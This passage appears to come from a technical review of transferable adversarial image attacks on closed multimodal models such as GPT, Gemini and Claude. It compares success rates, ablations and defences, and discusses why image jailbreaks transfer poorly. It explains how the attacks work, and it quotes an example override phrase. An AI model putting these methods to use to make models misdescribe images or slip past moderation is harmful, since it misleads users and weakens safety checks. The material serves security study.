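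Suppose the adversarial image has clusters A and B, and the target image has clusters C and D. The distances are 0.2 for A–C, 0.3 for A–D, 0.3 for B–C and 0.9 for B–D. If each adversarial cluster were matched to its nearest target cluster, both would be matched to C, and nothing would move the image towards D. Optimal transport has to use every cluster, so it pairs A with D and B with C, which gives a total distance of 0.6, compared with 1.1 for the other pairing. In practice the method allows partial matches. The attack then changes the pixels to reduce both this total and the distance between the global vectors.

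The rates in the table overstate what patch matching contributes, because FOA-Attack tries again with more clusters if its first attempt fails, while M-Attack gets only one attempt. If the attacker learns of the failure from the victim, FOA-Attack is also no longer a pure transfer attack. In a test on 100 images, a single FOA-Attack attempt succeeded on 76% with GPT-4o and 12% with Claude 3.5, compared with 73% and 10% for M-Attack. The second attempt raised FOA-Attack's rates to 81% and 16%.

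The ablation on 100 images is also weak evidence. On GPT-4o, success fell from 81% to 76% without the patch vectors, to 78% without the global vector and to 79% with equal weights for the three encoders. Differences of two to five images could easily be chance.

FOA-Attack's results show that private weights do not by themselves make a model harder to fool. The attack succeeded on 35.3% of images against Gemma-3-12B, whose weights are public, and on 75.1% against GPT-4o. It used neither model's weights, so the difference must come from how closely each model resembles the CLIP surrogates or from how fragile it is.

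### Momentum or feature matching

M-Attack takes plain I-FGSM steps. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced them with MI-FGSM, the success rate went from 95% to 93% on GPT-4o, from 78% to 91% on Gemini 2.0 and from 29% to 20% on Claude 3.5. The average over the three rose only from 67% to 68%, although momentum increased the perturbation's L2 norm by more than a quarter. The drop on Claude may be overstated, because the 29% came from a step size chosen for that model, and the plain version reached 26% with the usual step size.

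These attacks therefore do not depend on momentum, though it may help against some victim models. TA-Bench reported a similar result for classifiers, where the choice of momentum rule hardly mattered once the attack varied its inputs, as these attacks do with random crops.

Searching for flat maxima was not enough either. In Li, Zhao and colleagues' tests, SSA-CWA, which looks for flat regions shared by several surrogates, succeeded on 9% of images with GPT-4o, even at the threshold of 0.3. SSA-CWA and M-Attack used different surrogates, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of flatness.

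M-Attack's loss consists only of feature matching, but an attack that matches features too closely on the surrogate models transfers poorly. When Li, Zhao and colleagues matched whole images without cropping, the embeddings ended up closest to the target on the surrogates, but most attacks failed on the victim models. Dong and colleagues described the same kind of overfitting for I-FGSM.

The choice of surrogate encoders matters as much as the crops. Leaving out one of the three encoders cut success on GPT-4o from 95% to 66%. Leaving out a different one lowered success on GPT-4o only to 91%, but cut it on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%. An attacker who cannot test on the victim model would not know which encoder to keep.

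It is unclear how much plain matching can achieve, because the two groups got very different results for AttackVLM, which uses neither crops nor an ensemble. With the same CLIP encoder, AttackVLM succeeded against GPT-4o on 2% of images in Li, Zhao and colleagues' tests and on 39.7% in Jia, Gao and colleagues' tests, even though the second group used a stricter threshold. The implementations probably differ in some important way. If the higher figure is right, AttackVLM achieves about two thirds of M-Attack's success on GPT-4o with one encoder and no cropping.

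### Models released in 2026

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) reran M-Attack and FOA-Attack on newer models and compared them with IAU-FOA, a successor to FOA-Attack. The team includes several of FOA-Attack's inventors, so this is not an independent test. They used 1,000 pairs of images, ε = 16/255, a threshold of 0.5 and five surrogates instead of three. MPCAttack, another embedding attack, was the strongest competitor on average. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the victims. They tested the last three victims in the table in August 2026, without M-Attack and FOA-Attack.

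| Victim | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5 | 35.0 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9 | 34.0 | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5 | 58.1 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 71.3 | 81.2 |

The weakest attack in the comparison scored about 0.1%, so chance resemblance between descriptions cannot explain these rates. M-Attack does half as well on GPT-5.5 as it did on GPT-4o, but Claude has gone from the hardest model to attack to the easiest. The surrogates changed along with the target models, so the figures do not show whether any company's models have become more robust. FOA-Attack's lead over M-Attack averaged five points across six commercial models, compared with 15 points on GPT-4o in 2025.

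IAU-FOA changes FOA-Attack in two ways. It no longer forces a match between clusters that have no good partner, and at each step it averages gradients over five copies of the image with altered brightness and colour. In an ablation on 100 pairs and six commercial models, the copies mattered more. Success fell from 85.5% to 81.2% when the attack forced all matches again, and to 67.5% without the altered copies. When Admix, the older transformation for attacks on classifiers, produced the five copies, success was 81.8%, so most of the gain comes from varying the input, and the kind of variation matters less. Removing patch matching lowered success to 69.2%, a larger effect than in the 2025 test.

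Jia, Qin and colleagues chose some of IAU-FOA's settings by testing on the six commercial victims. The August tests used five victims that were not used for this tuning. IAU-FOA averaged 66.7% on them, 21.5 points more than MPCAttack, so the tuning does not account for its lead. The 100 pairs in the ablation were also easier than average. On the full 1,000 pairs, IAU-FOA's success rate on the six models was 75.0% instead of 85.5%, and its competitors' rates were also about ten points lower.

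Preprocessing that the attacker doesn't know about offers limited protection. On the 100 easier pairs, JPEG compression before the image reached the victim model lowered IAU-FOA's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. The strongest of six defences, a network trained to remove perturbations, lowered it to 58.7%. The attacker did not adapt to these defences, so the figures may overstate how well they protect.

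*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows that such images can also work through the ordinary websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All three models described a picture of a pizza in terms of elephants and their surroundings. In another example, descriptions of a bird included metallic or scissor-like features, a partial success at best. Because these examples were selected, they show that the attack can survive whatever processing the websites apply, but not how often it does.

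### Image jailbreaks

A jailbreak makes a model comply with harmful requests that it was trained to refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried to build images that would jailbreak models other than the ones used to create them. They used more than 40 open vision-language models with different encoders, language models and training data. For each attack, they adjusted an image to make harmful answers to a set of requests as likely as possible. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the models' answers were.

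The attacks always worked on the surrogate, and safety training did not noticeably slow them. But when Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 models one at a time, the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. Ensembles did not help either. Each of three images jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble and none outside it. On classifiers, by contrast, adding surrogates had been among the most reliable ways to improve transfer.

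They then looked for conditions under which transfer might be easier, using models that had started from identical weights:

| Difference between surrogate and victim | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Victim had additional training data | Partial: score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| Victim trained longer on the same data | Partial, fading with more training |
| Victim trained in two stages instead of one | None |

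The surrogate's own score was about 87.5%. The attack transferred well only when it used eight models closely related to the victim, and even then it failed against the model with two-stage training. An attacker is unlikely to find eight public models closely related to a company's private model.

Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They cite other researchers who claim such transfer between open models, and note key differences between the two studies. They contrast their findings with text jailbreaks, which earlier researchers transferred from open language models to commercial ones.

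### Changing what a model sees

The results of M-Attack and its successors are consistent with these failures. These attacks change what the model recognises in an image, while a jailbreak has to change how the model responds to a request. A model that describes an elephant where a person sees a pizza is still answering the question helpfully, as it was trained to.

Attacks that change what a model recognizes in an image likely transfer more easily than jailbreaks because separately trained encoders learn many of the same concepts. Most have probably been trained on thousands of pictures of elephants, so a perturbation that adds elephant-like features on several open encoders will probably add them on a hidden one too. Photographs don't depict instructions such as "ignore your safety training", so a jailbreak has no such common target. It probably exploits how one particular language model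 reacts to unusual vectors.

The experiment with two-stage training supports this explanation. The training that Schaeffer and colleagues describe changes only the language model and the connector between it and the encoder. The surrogate and victim therefore presumably shared an encoder and computed the same vectors from the image, but only the surrogate gave harmful answers. The attack on the victim must have failed after the encoder. An attack that only has to change the description would have had its effect before that point.

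M-Attack succeeded on 94% of images against OpenAI's reasoning model o1, about as often as against GPT-4o. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that such models reason only in text, after the encoder has already misrepresented the image.

This explanation still needs a direct test. Schaeffer and colleagues did not try to change descriptions, the embedding attacks were not designed to override refusals, and the two lines of work used different surrogate and victim models. A false description can cause harm without a jailbreak, for example if a moderation system relies on it to decide which images to block.
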